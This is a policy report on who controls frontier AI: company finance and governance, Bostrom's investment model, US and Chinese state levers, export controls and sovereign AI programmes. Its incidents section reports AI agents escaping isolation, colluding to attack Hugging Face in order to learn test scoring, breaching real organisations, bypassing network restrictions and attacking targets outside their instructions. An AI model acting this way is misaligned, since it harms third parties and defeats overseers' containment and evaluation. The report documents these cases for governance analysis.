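Suppliers have a weaker hold, because a large customer can spread its orders among them. Anthropic's prospectus lists contracts with seven suppliers, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, that total about $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). But Anthropic will pay one of the seven, SpaceX, about $9.3 billion a quarter once it has delivered all the contracted capacity. That is nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Either company can end the contract at 90 days' notice, according to finanzen.net's *SpaceX-Aktie*. Musk would lose a great deal of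 money by cutting off Anthropic, a competitor, but he could do it faster than Anthropic could replace the capacity.

Many suppliers also invest in the AI firms they supply. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought the $26 billion of Anthropic shares sold alongside the public offering, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A year earlier, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI and Nvidia committed $30 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Such deals make suppliers less likely to refuse outright to supply a firm, since refusing would damage their own investment. They also mean that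 a firm could lose its funding and its discounts at the same time if its suppliers' sales fell.

Shareholders cannot easily remove Anthropic's leaders. Its seven co-founders share 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026). Investors can still refuse to put in more money, and that threat grows as the computing bills arrive. Such a firm can defy any single investor, customer or supplier, but not all its investors together or its own government for long.

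### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

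Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI had relied on the agents' isolation, and nobody there recognised in time that the isolation had failed. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

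Anthropic's problems emerged more slowly. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April, as much as three months earlier. Anthropic then stopped cyber evaluations by outside testers and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident. These cases suggest weak checks on how staff and contractors set up tests, which become more dangerous as models improve.

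OpenAI acted faster after the next incident. On 20 September an agent in training got round a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. If so, the pause came much more than five days after the incidents that prompted it.

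OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a firm catching a problem before customers were exposed to it. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within the tasks it was authorised to do. In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the release. OpenAI still launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

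In all these cases the firm itself decided whether to stop, and for how long. Washington could probably have used the powers behind the June order, but the other outside checks were slow or weak:

- The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer and competition law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the industry, and a senator had opened an inquiry into OpenAI earlier that month. Neither had stopped a training run.
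- Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, before its release. With safeguards off, it attacked simulated targets outside its instructions in 29 per cent of runs. The institute published this on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, and it has no power to block one.
- New York's law on frontier AI takes effect only in January 2027, and September's White House accord is voluntary.
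- A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause a catastrophe, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. A court might award damages or order changes, but years could pass first.

A pause would cost a firm less than the full amount of its computing bills. Anthropic has to pay for its chips whether or not it trains models on them, but it has more customers than it can serve, so it could sell some of the idle capacity. It would lose more later, when competitors released better models. A two-week pause is shorter than any gap that current tests can measure between the leading American firms. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in September that a much longer slowdown, of "an extra year or two", could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. No firm has a lead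 that long, so he called on the whole industry to slow down.

On the day of the share sale, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The company's written policy is weaker. Semafor reported that in February the company had dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei may well mean what he said, but the founders' votes, which protect him from impatient shareholders, would also protect him if he changed his mind.

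### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, asks whether private firms could nevertheless be the least bad builders of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. He offers the model for comparison with other proposals and says he isn't highly confident in it. It has five parts:

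- *Wide international shareholding.* People and governments everywhere may buy shares, including rivals of the host country, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Some shares could carry more votes than others, and the stronger ones might go only to citizens of countries that accept common rules for AI.
- *Protection from expropriation.* The host government promises not to nationalise the firm, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The firm also spreads its data centres across several countries, so that no single government can seize them all.
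- *Stronger corporate governance.* The board meets more often than usual and has its own means of oversight. Ideally, charities with a duty to humanity own a significant part of the company.
- *A government framework.* The host sets safety standards, and it can block a product or halt work on more advanced models until the firm meets them.
- *Added international agreements.* These could include shared safety rules, arms control or non-aggression pacts, as far as states will accept them.

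Bostrom mainly argues that property law already exists and has been tested, whereas an international AI project would need years of negotiation. Influential people who own shares would have a reason to defend the arrangement. Foreign governments that share in the profits would have less reason to race or resort to sabotage. He doesn't expect shares alone to make a country like China give up its own programme, but thinks they might reduce its urgency.

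The present system already resembles the first part. Investors from the United Arab Emirates have joined OpenAI's latest funding round, and the Saudi company Humain invested $3 billion in xAI. The second part is largely missing, as the June order showed, and the promises in the fourth part are mostly voluntary.

Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than nationalisation. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction p of the world's people share something equally and the rest get nothing, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a nationalised American project would have a coefficient of 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. He estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

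That comparison works for profits but not for control of a company like Anthropic. Suppose a handful of founders hold half the votes and everyone else's votes are spread as shares are worldwide. Then everyone else's part of the total is halved, which halves the distance from complete inequality:

1 − (1 − 0.91) × 0.5 ≈ 0.96

Control would be as concentrated under private firms as under nationalisation, and voters can at least remove a government. Bostrom wants voting rights as well as profits to be widely held, so this objection applies more to the firms as they are than to his ideal.

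Bostrom's division of powers gives both the company and the state a veto. The company decides what to develop and sell, and the state can forbid it, so a dangerous system would need the agreement of both. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 over military use of its models shows that a firm may refuse the government. The company's veto is weaker when there are several firms because, as Bostrom concedes, a competitor can supply what one firm refuses to.

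The most serious objection is that neither veto stops a firm from seizing power for itself. Its leaders wouldn't have to sell anything or ask permission, because they could use their most capable AI internally, as developers already do for months before a release. Protection from expropriation would make such a seizure harder to stop, because the state would have given up some of its legal power to take over the company, and some of the data centres would be abroad.

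Bostrom responds to worries about coups by arguing that the rules on property, investors' rights and company management are well established and tied into civilian society. By contrast, only a few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. This is a reasonable argument against a secret state project, but it doesn't explain who would catch a firm's leaders in time. His more useful suggestion is to place government representatives inside the company or have a board monitor it continuously. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit outside evaluators on similar terms. Those evaluators may struggle to notice misuse that a firm's leaders are trying to hide, since OpenAI itself took a week to recognise what its own agents had done.

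## The United States and China as builders

According to the British think tank Chatham House, only the United States and China seek to dominate frontier AI. Neither government trains a frontier model of its own, and each relies on its power over the companies that do. Either government could stop a company, but it is less clear that it could replace one or make one build what the state wants.

The US government has six ways to gain more control, from the least to the most intrusive:

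| Route | Legal basis | Cost to the government | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contracts | Procurement law | The price of the service | Weeks to months |
| Priority orders | Defense Production Act | The normal price | Two to three weeks for a firm to accept or reject |
| Approval of releases and customers | Export law for foreign customers; a new statute for Americans | Mainly staff for testing and licensing | Days for an export order; perhaps years for a statute |
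| Equity stakes | The firm's consent, and money from Congress | About $325 billion for a tenth of both Anthropic and OpenAI | Months |
| Takeover | An act of Congress, with compensation | About $3.25 trillion for both | Months to years |
| State laboratory | Money from Congress | About $125 billion a year on Leicht's budget | At least two years to a first frontier model |

The prices are based on valuations of about $2 trillion for Anthropic, from its stock-market debut in November 2026, and $1.25 trillion for OpenAI, from its latest funding round.

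### Contracts and memorandum NSPM-11

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The full $200 million is about 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so losing the contract would not hurt the company much.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, requires defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, even if they are only subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* interprets this as a threat to AI companies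 that want to limit how the government uses their products.

The US government is thus asking its own suppliers for AI that nobody else can switch off, which is also what other countries want from the United States. A contract can secure a copy of a model on government machines, but if the developer refuses to sell the next model, the contract can't secure that one and the government's copy would become outdated. Trump's remedy was to have agencies buy from several developers, which works as long as at least one good developer is willing to sell.

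### Priority orders

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill orders for national defence before other orders. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 such orders a year, mostly for ordinary military supplies. But the regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and an AI developer could argue that this exception covers a model without its usual safeguards. In February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Act. It labelled the company a supply-chain risk instead, which left open whether the exception would apply.

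Priority orders under the Defense Production Act would be more useful for obtaining chips. Washington could require Nvidia to supply a government programme first, which no foreign coalition could do. It could not use the Act to seize chips that companies already own, because Congress let the Act's requisition powers lapse in 1953. A state programme would also get some of its chips by delaying deliveries to the American developers that give the country its lead.

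### Approval of releases

The June 2026 export order showed that the US government can already choose a developer's foreign customers. The government has no general power to approve releases to Americans, and Trump chose a voluntary system for those.

He set it up on 2 June 2026 through the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order. It works like this:

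1. The government measures a model's hacking ability with a classified set of tests.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

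Developers can decline to take part, and the executive order creates no power to license models. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the review could become compulsory in practice, because companies that stay out may face informal pressure once their competitors join. Even a compulsory review would miss some dangers. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that rules about release pay too little attention to how companies run and contain their models, citing OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

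Belfield outlined a stricter system in 2024. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval both to train and to release. Companies that refused would be unable to accumulate enough advanced chips. The burden would fall on a few companies once or twice a year. President Biden had taken the first step by ordering companies to report runs above 10²⁶ calculations, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Approval rights would also only let the state block a model, not make researchers invent a better one.

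### The September accord and the new federal office

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 leaves the checks to the companies. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside evaluator checks it again, and a board committee makes sure managers fix any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method.

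On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the director of the federal personnel office. The force coordinates policy. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing giving it a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton opposes a pause because other countries would carry on, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

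Neither the Force nor the Justice Department's new task force builds AI. The Force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which cites Reuters. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027. The Justice Department's task force, created in November, coordinates investigations and lawsuits, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

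By February, Clayton will face a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won both houses in November. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* gives them at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats on early counts. The more intrusive routes all need congressional money or votes, so Trump could not pursue them far without Democratic support.

### Buying shares or whole companies

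In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion of grants into a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel. Buying a tenth of each of Anthropic and OpenAI would cost about 37 times as much and give the government little control. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes through their special share, so the government could buy every other share and still lack a majority of the votes.

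A "golden share" would be cheaper. The US government obtained one in US Steel in June 2025 as a condition of approving the company's sale to Nippon Steel, paying nothing for a veto over decisions such as closing plants. It could demand something similar from an AI developer in return for export licences, though this would give it the power to block decisions, not the ability to do research.

Buying Anthropic and OpenAI outright would cost about a tenth of a year's American national income, or six and a half times Leicht's whole budget, even without the premium buyers usually pay. If the government borrowed the money at 4 per cent, it would pay $130 billion a year in interest. It would receive the companies' revenue, but it would also take on OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments. It would still not own Google's models, which belong to a company worth several trillion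 dollars more.

A president who simply seized an AI developer would probably lose in court. In April 1952, Harry Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and the owners got their mills back. An AI company might not recover as fully, because officials could copy its models before the court ruled.

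A financial crisis would lower the price of a government stake in an AI developer. In 2008 the US government took 79.9 per cent of the insurer AIG in return for an $85 billion rescue loan. Of the leading developers, OpenAI is the easiest to imagine needing such a rescue, because it relies on investors to cover about half its costs.

The lag formula gives a rough idea of what a takeover could achieve. Suppose the government merged three equally large developers. With three times the computing power and equally good algorithms, the merged programme would gain

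ln 3 / ln 15 = 1.10 / 2.71 = 0.41 years,

or about five months, over any one of them. But on the same assumptions algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If researchers left and the programme's algorithms fell a year behind, the whole gain would disappear. Departures are likely, since a buyout would turn the shares that tie employees to the company into cash, and the government cannot force them to stay.

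The better argument for a merger is that it would end the race between American developers. They could then use their joint lead over China for safety work, which no single firm can do now. A binding rule on all of them might achieve the same for much less money.

### A state laboratory

The Department of Energy already runs laboratories with supercomputers and long experience handling nuclear secrets. Trump's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, links their computers and data for AI research, and NSPM-11 extended it to national security. The memorandum also lets agencies develop AI themselves where commercial products don't meet their needs, and orders a plan for high-security AI data centres. All of this depends on funding from Congress, and none of it yet approaches a frontier programme.

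Standard federal salaries top out a little below $200,000, while Leicht budgets about $3.3 million a year for each member of the technical staff. White House instructions to use special pay rules and create a reserve of outside experts may attract some specialists, but they can't close that gap. A contractor could run the laboratory, as contractors run Los Alamos, and pay more.

The government's clearest advantage is security. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, the level likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The government has more experience keeping out foreign spies. It can share that experience without owning a laboratory, and NSPM-11 offers willing companies help with vetting staff and protecting data centres.

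### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

Advocates of a state programme often point to the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. Measured against the economy, Leicht's budget is about the same size:

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Leicht's budget, if the United States paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in the money of the time | About $2 billion | About $26 billion | About $500 billion |
| Share of American national income | 0.4% in the peak year | 0.4% in the peak year | 0.4% a year for four years |
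| Staff | About 130,000 at the peak | About 400,000 at the peak | About 3,000, excluding builders and suppliers |
| Time to the main goal | Three years | Eight years | Two years, if things go well |

Money is therefore not the main obstacle for the United States. Anthropic alone has committed to spending nearly as much each year until 2030.

An AI programme would be harder to keep secret today than the atomic bomb was in the 1940s. Roosevelt's officials hid the bomb's cost in the Army's budget and waited until 1944 to brief congressional leaders, though Soviet spies still obtained the design. A gigawatt data centre is visible from space and needs a grid connection, but a government could train a secret model in one that everyone knows about.

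Apollo was public, and Congress voted on its funding every year. That made NASA accountable, but its budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing. An AI programme that took eight years would have to keep its funding through four congressional elections.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo differ most from a government AI programme in who holds the expertise. In 1942 no company knew how to build an atomic bomb or had customers for one. The government recruited physicists from universities, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plants for its costs plus one dollar. Companies also built most of Apollo's hardware, but the government was the only customer for Moon landers. Today the methods for building advanced AI, and the people who know them, are inside companies that have millions of customers and can turn the government down.

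A state AI programme would also have a different kind of goal from the Manhattan Project or Apollo. One successful test proved that the bomb worked, and one Moon landing fulfilled Kennedy's promise. A frontier model is overtaken within months, so the programme would have to keep spending at that rate for as long as the state wanted to stay at the frontier.

### State direction in China

China's leading developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance, are companies too. State-backed laboratories have tried to lead. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but companies later overtook the academy. The best-known of them, DeepSeek, grew out of a hedge fund.

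Beijing needs fewer new laws than Washington to direct technology companies. In 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin on what would have been the largest listing in history. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board.

Beijing can also restrict releases. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public. These rules cover services inside China more clearly than weights published for foreigners, but officials could stop open releases through export law or a private instruction. Any country that relies on Chinese open-weight models as a reserve could then lose access to new ones.

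So far the Chinese state has put more emphasis on using AI than on reaching the frontier. Chatham House judges that China's priority is to spread less advanced AI through everyday life. Private investors in China put $9.3 billion into AI in 2024, against $109.1 billion in the United States, according to Chatham House. The state makes up part of the difference. It set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) that year, and cities such as Shenzhen offer AI specialists free housing and cheaper rent.

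China is better placed on electricity. Its solar capacity grew from 609 to 887 gigawatts in 2024. Even allowing for the low average output of solar panels, the capacity added that year alone would supply perhaps six times the electricity Leicht's project would use.

Beijing could also concentrate the country's chips in one developer. By the formula, raising that developer's share of China's computing power from a tenth to a half would gain it ln 5 / ln 15 = 0.59 years, or about seven months, which is as long as China's average lag since 2023. However, the other developers would lose most of their chips, and China would be relying on one team's ideas. Washington could respond by merging its own developers.

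### Chip export controls

American export controls limit how much computing power Beijing could concentrate. Since 2023 the main criterion has been a chip's total processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. Some lower-scoring chips also need one because they have high performance for their area.

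Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, scores about 2,400. It is poor for training, but its fast memory makes it useful for inference.

The US government has changed its rules on chip sales to China several times. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 it made chips scoring up to 21,000 eligible for licences. These include the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory, but not the Blackwell generation, which scores about 36,000. The Chinese government has also restricted the trade, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

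Huawei's Ascend 910C has about four-fifths of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, but China struggles to make enough chips like it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output is under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to build up fine patterns in several passes with older ones, which takes longer and spoils more chips. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce because the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024.

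### What each state still needs from abroad

China cannot yet replace American chip designs, foreign memory or the foreign data centres where its companies rent computing power. Even its domestic chips depend on lithography machines bought from ASML, Dutch spare parts and Japanese chemicals. Chinese engineers have reportedly built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, but it is still a long way from mass production.

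The United States needs TSMC's factories in Taiwan, ASML's machines and South Korean memory. It has some leverage over ASML, whose most advanced machines use a light source made in San Diego. It has less leverage over China, which refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that chipmaking equipment and many other machines require. In 2025 Beijing's threat to restrict rare earth exports helped persuade Washington to suspend a rule broadening its export controls for a year.

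If a war or blockade closed TSMC's factories in Taiwan, American developers would lose most of their supply of new chips, while China's SMIC could keep making its less advanced chips. American developers would still have far more chips installed than Chinese developers, but those would wear out or become outdated within several years.

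## Other single countries

No country outside the United States and China has a programme under way that could reach the frontier, and most could not afford one alone. Leicht's budget for a coalition, about $125 billion a year for four years, would take roughly 3 per cent of national income in Japan, India or the United Kingdom, 4 per cent in France, 7 per cent in South Korea and 11 per cent in Saudi Arabia, compared with 0.4 per cent in the United States. It is more than Britain spends on its army, navy and air force together.

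The United Arab Emirates would need more than 20 per cent of its income, but it could pay from savings, since Abu Dhabi's state investment funds hold well over $1 trillion. However, it does not have American permission to buy enough chips. Leicht's programme needs about 3 million, and in November 2025 the United States authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42, the main Emirati AI company, and as many to Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain. The Emirates would also have to recruit most of the researchers from abroad.

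Japan and South Korea have more to bargain with, because chipmakers everywhere need Japanese chemicals and Korean memory. But neither country makes an AI processor that could replace Nvidia's on this scale. Any of the seven would therefore need American consent to reach the frontier, and Washington could later withdraw it.

### Seven programmes compared

Governments often announce large sums, so the table separates plans from money already spent or raised. No common test ranks the seven countries' models, so the lags are rough calculations using the earlier formula. They assume that each country used all its listed chips for one model and had algorithms as good as the leader's. The leader here is xAI's Colossus 2, which has about 550,000 current-generation chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. "Est." marks power figures calculated from the number of chips.

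| Country | Announced | Spent, raised or built | Chips and power | National models | Lag on those chips | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Up to £500m for start-ups; £1.1bn hardware plan; almost £4bn of private pledges | £225m for Isambard-AI | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s; 5 MW | Lumen Sovereign, in development | 24 months | American models and chips |
| France | €109bn, mostly private | $830m borrowed by Mistral | 13,800 Blackwells, for a new site; 44 MW | Mistral's | 16 months | American chips |
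| UAE | 5 GW campus | Reportedly $148bn, at home and abroad | Over 4,000 Blackwells in a government cloud; 13 MW est. | Falcon, K2 Think | 22 months | American export licences |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100bn; 2,200 MW | No reliable total | Licence for 35,000 Blackwells; 110 MW est. | ALLaM | 12 months, once installed | American export licences |
| India | About $1.25bn of public money | $5.5bn raised by firms | 38,000 of mixed types; 50–70 MW est. | Sarvam, BharatGen | At least 16 months | American chips and cloud services |
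| Japan | About ¥1 trillion for home-built models | No reliable total | 6,128 Nvidia H200s in its ABCI 3.0 supercomputer; 8–11 MW est. | PLaMo, Sarashina | 24 months | American chips |
| South Korea | ₩530bn for a model contest; 260,000 Nvidia chips by 2030 | Grants of undisclosed size | Up to 1,536 H200s for one model; 2–3 MW est. | K-EXAONE, A.X K1 | 30 months | American chips |

These lags are more useful as a guide to scale than as a ranking. India's chips are spread across many providers, so it would be hard to use them together for a single training run. Copying would shorten the lags, but every country on the list would still lag by more than the best open-weight models do.

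South Korea's 260,000 chips would change its position most. If one programme had them all today, its calculated lag would fall to about three months. But deliveries will continue until 2030, by which time the leaders' clusters will have grown many times over, and most of the chips will go to companies such as Samsung and Hyundai for their own use.

### The CNAS index

The broadest count of these programmes is CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which the Center for a New American Security first published in April. It leaves out the United States and China. To qualify, a project must pass three tests:

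- A government supports it with a law, contract or formal agreement, and also with something material, such as money, land or computing time. A ministerial endorsement is not enough.
- Its stated purpose is to protect national security, the economy or the country's language and culture.
- The public contribution is at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. If the budget is secret, the researchers judge the project's size from its hardware or other evidence.

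In April, the UAE and Japan accounted for more than two-thirds of all disclosed investment in CNAS's index of sovereign AI projects. About 70 per cent of projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those had an American one. The August update, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, covered 184 projects. It put the two countries' share of investment at just under two-thirds and that of the ten largest spenders at about 90 per cent. The share of projects with a disclosed foreign partner had fallen to 63 per cent.

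That fall probably overstates the move towards independence. CNAS counts chip suppliers as partners, and it finds it hard to imagine any computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near future. Many projects with no disclosed partner presumably have an undisclosed chip supplier.

The investment totals need even more caution because, as CNAS warns, they combine early plans, signed contracts and money already spent. For example, CNAS gives Abu Dhabi's government cloud a budget of $3.54 billion and a little over 4,000 Blackwell chips, or about $885,000 a chip. A chip in a full rack of the newer Vera Rubin generation costs about $104,000. The $3.54 billion matches the 13 billion dirhams that Abu Dhabi set aside for its entire government digital strategy for 2025–27, so most of it probably pays for other things. The Emirates' lead in the index is likely real, but its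 size is doubtful.

The figures on models are more reliable, because developers usually publish the details. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), about 40 per cent of the model projects now train from scratch, and the number of such models has roughly doubled every year. All of them are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

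A small model can still be the best tool for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. The adapted model translates them better than one of Meta's Llama models. Most other governments start from a foreign open-weight model, usually Llama, though six countries now have projects built on Chinese models.

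### What India and the Emirates learned

*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, compares India, a large democracy with many engineers, with the United Arab Emirates, a small monarchy with a great deal of money. Joshi concludes that neither can become fully independent, and that both do better by choosing which dependencies to accept.

India has concentrated on models and rules for data. Sarvam's models are meant to cover all 22 official languages, and rural patients can already use them to consult doctors over WhatsApp. But American firms supplied all 38,000 processors in the government's computing scheme.

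The UAE tried to work with both Chinese and American companies until 2023, when the United States restricted chip exports to the country because of its Chinese links. It then turned towards American suppliers, which in Joshi's view replaced one dependence with another. The country has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI since the start of 2024, or about $60 billion a year, nearly half the annual cost of Leicht's programme. Much of that money went into foreign companies and data centres, so it bought influence more than domestic capability.

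Joshi's example of a better approach is a February 2026 deal for G42 to build a supercomputer in India with chips from the American company Cerebras. The Emirates provide the money, and Indian law governs the data. The machine's advertised speed is 8 exaflops, or 8 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second. If that figure refers to 16-bit numbers, it equals about 8,000 H100s. The machine would help Indian researchers, but it is tiny by frontier standards.

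The deal would make India dependent on Abu Dhabi for the service as well as on Washington for the chips, because G42 plans to own and run such sites for its customers. But the machine is in India, which makes a sudden cut-off harder than it would be for a service supplied from abroad.

Joshi also credits the Emirates' investments in American companies with securing reliable access to frontier AI. The American export order to Anthropic, issued five days before her essay appeared on 17 June 2026, covered every foreign person, including investors. The investments may have helped the Emirates buy chips, but they didn't stop the country from losing access to models.

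### The British programme

Britain has strong AI researchers and is home to Google DeepMind's headquarters, but DeepMind belongs to an American company. The government's main response is the Sovereign AI Unit, which began investing in April 2026 with up to £500 million. The unit works like a venture capital fund. It has bought shares in Callosum, which makes AI infrastructure; OLIX, which designs chips; and Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver founded after leading DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning.

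British start-ups can also get up to a million chip-hours on public supercomputers, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. That maximum is about a third of the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported using for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024.

Demand for compute far exceeds supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the unit received over 200 applications for a total of 67 million chip-hours in its first three months. Isambard-AI, the UK's most powerful public AI machine, has 5,448 chips and could supply at most 48 million chip-hours a year, so the applicants asked for 17 months of its entire output.

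Isambard-AI in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski cite 130 to 180 megawatts for a cluster of 100,000 chips, roughly 25 to 35 times as much. Their figures come from a blog post and a consultancy but are plausible for the chips involved. A cluster of that size is no longer the largest, since Colossus 2 has more than five times as many chips.

Another comparison uses the total number of calculations. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. At DeepSeek's efficiency, Isambard-AI could do about 5 × 10²⁵ in a year if it did nothing else:

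48 million chip-hours × (3 × 10²⁴ calculations ÷ 2.8 million chip-hours) ≈ 5 × 10²⁵

Britain's best public machine would thus need two years to reach a threshold that the leading developers have already passed.

The government's £1.1 billion hardware plan will help, but slowly. Blackman (2026), in *UK pumps money into sovereign AI*, reports that £750 million of it will pay for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and that the plan also supports British chip companies. The supercomputer is due in 2030. At Bernstein's October prices, £750 million would buy a data centre of 25 to 29 megawatts, perhaps a fifth of the 100,000-chip cluster. AMD and the cloud company Nebius have together pledged almost £4 billion more. Their machines would be in Britain, but foreign companies would supply or own them.

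The best-known British model project is Lumen Sovereign, which the London company Cosine is training on Isambard-AI. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) lists BT, NatWest, BAE Systems and other large organisations that have agreed to help design it. These agreements are memoranda of understanding, not orders. Cosine says it will build the model from its own data instead of adapting an existing one, and that customers will be able to run it on machines with no internet connection.

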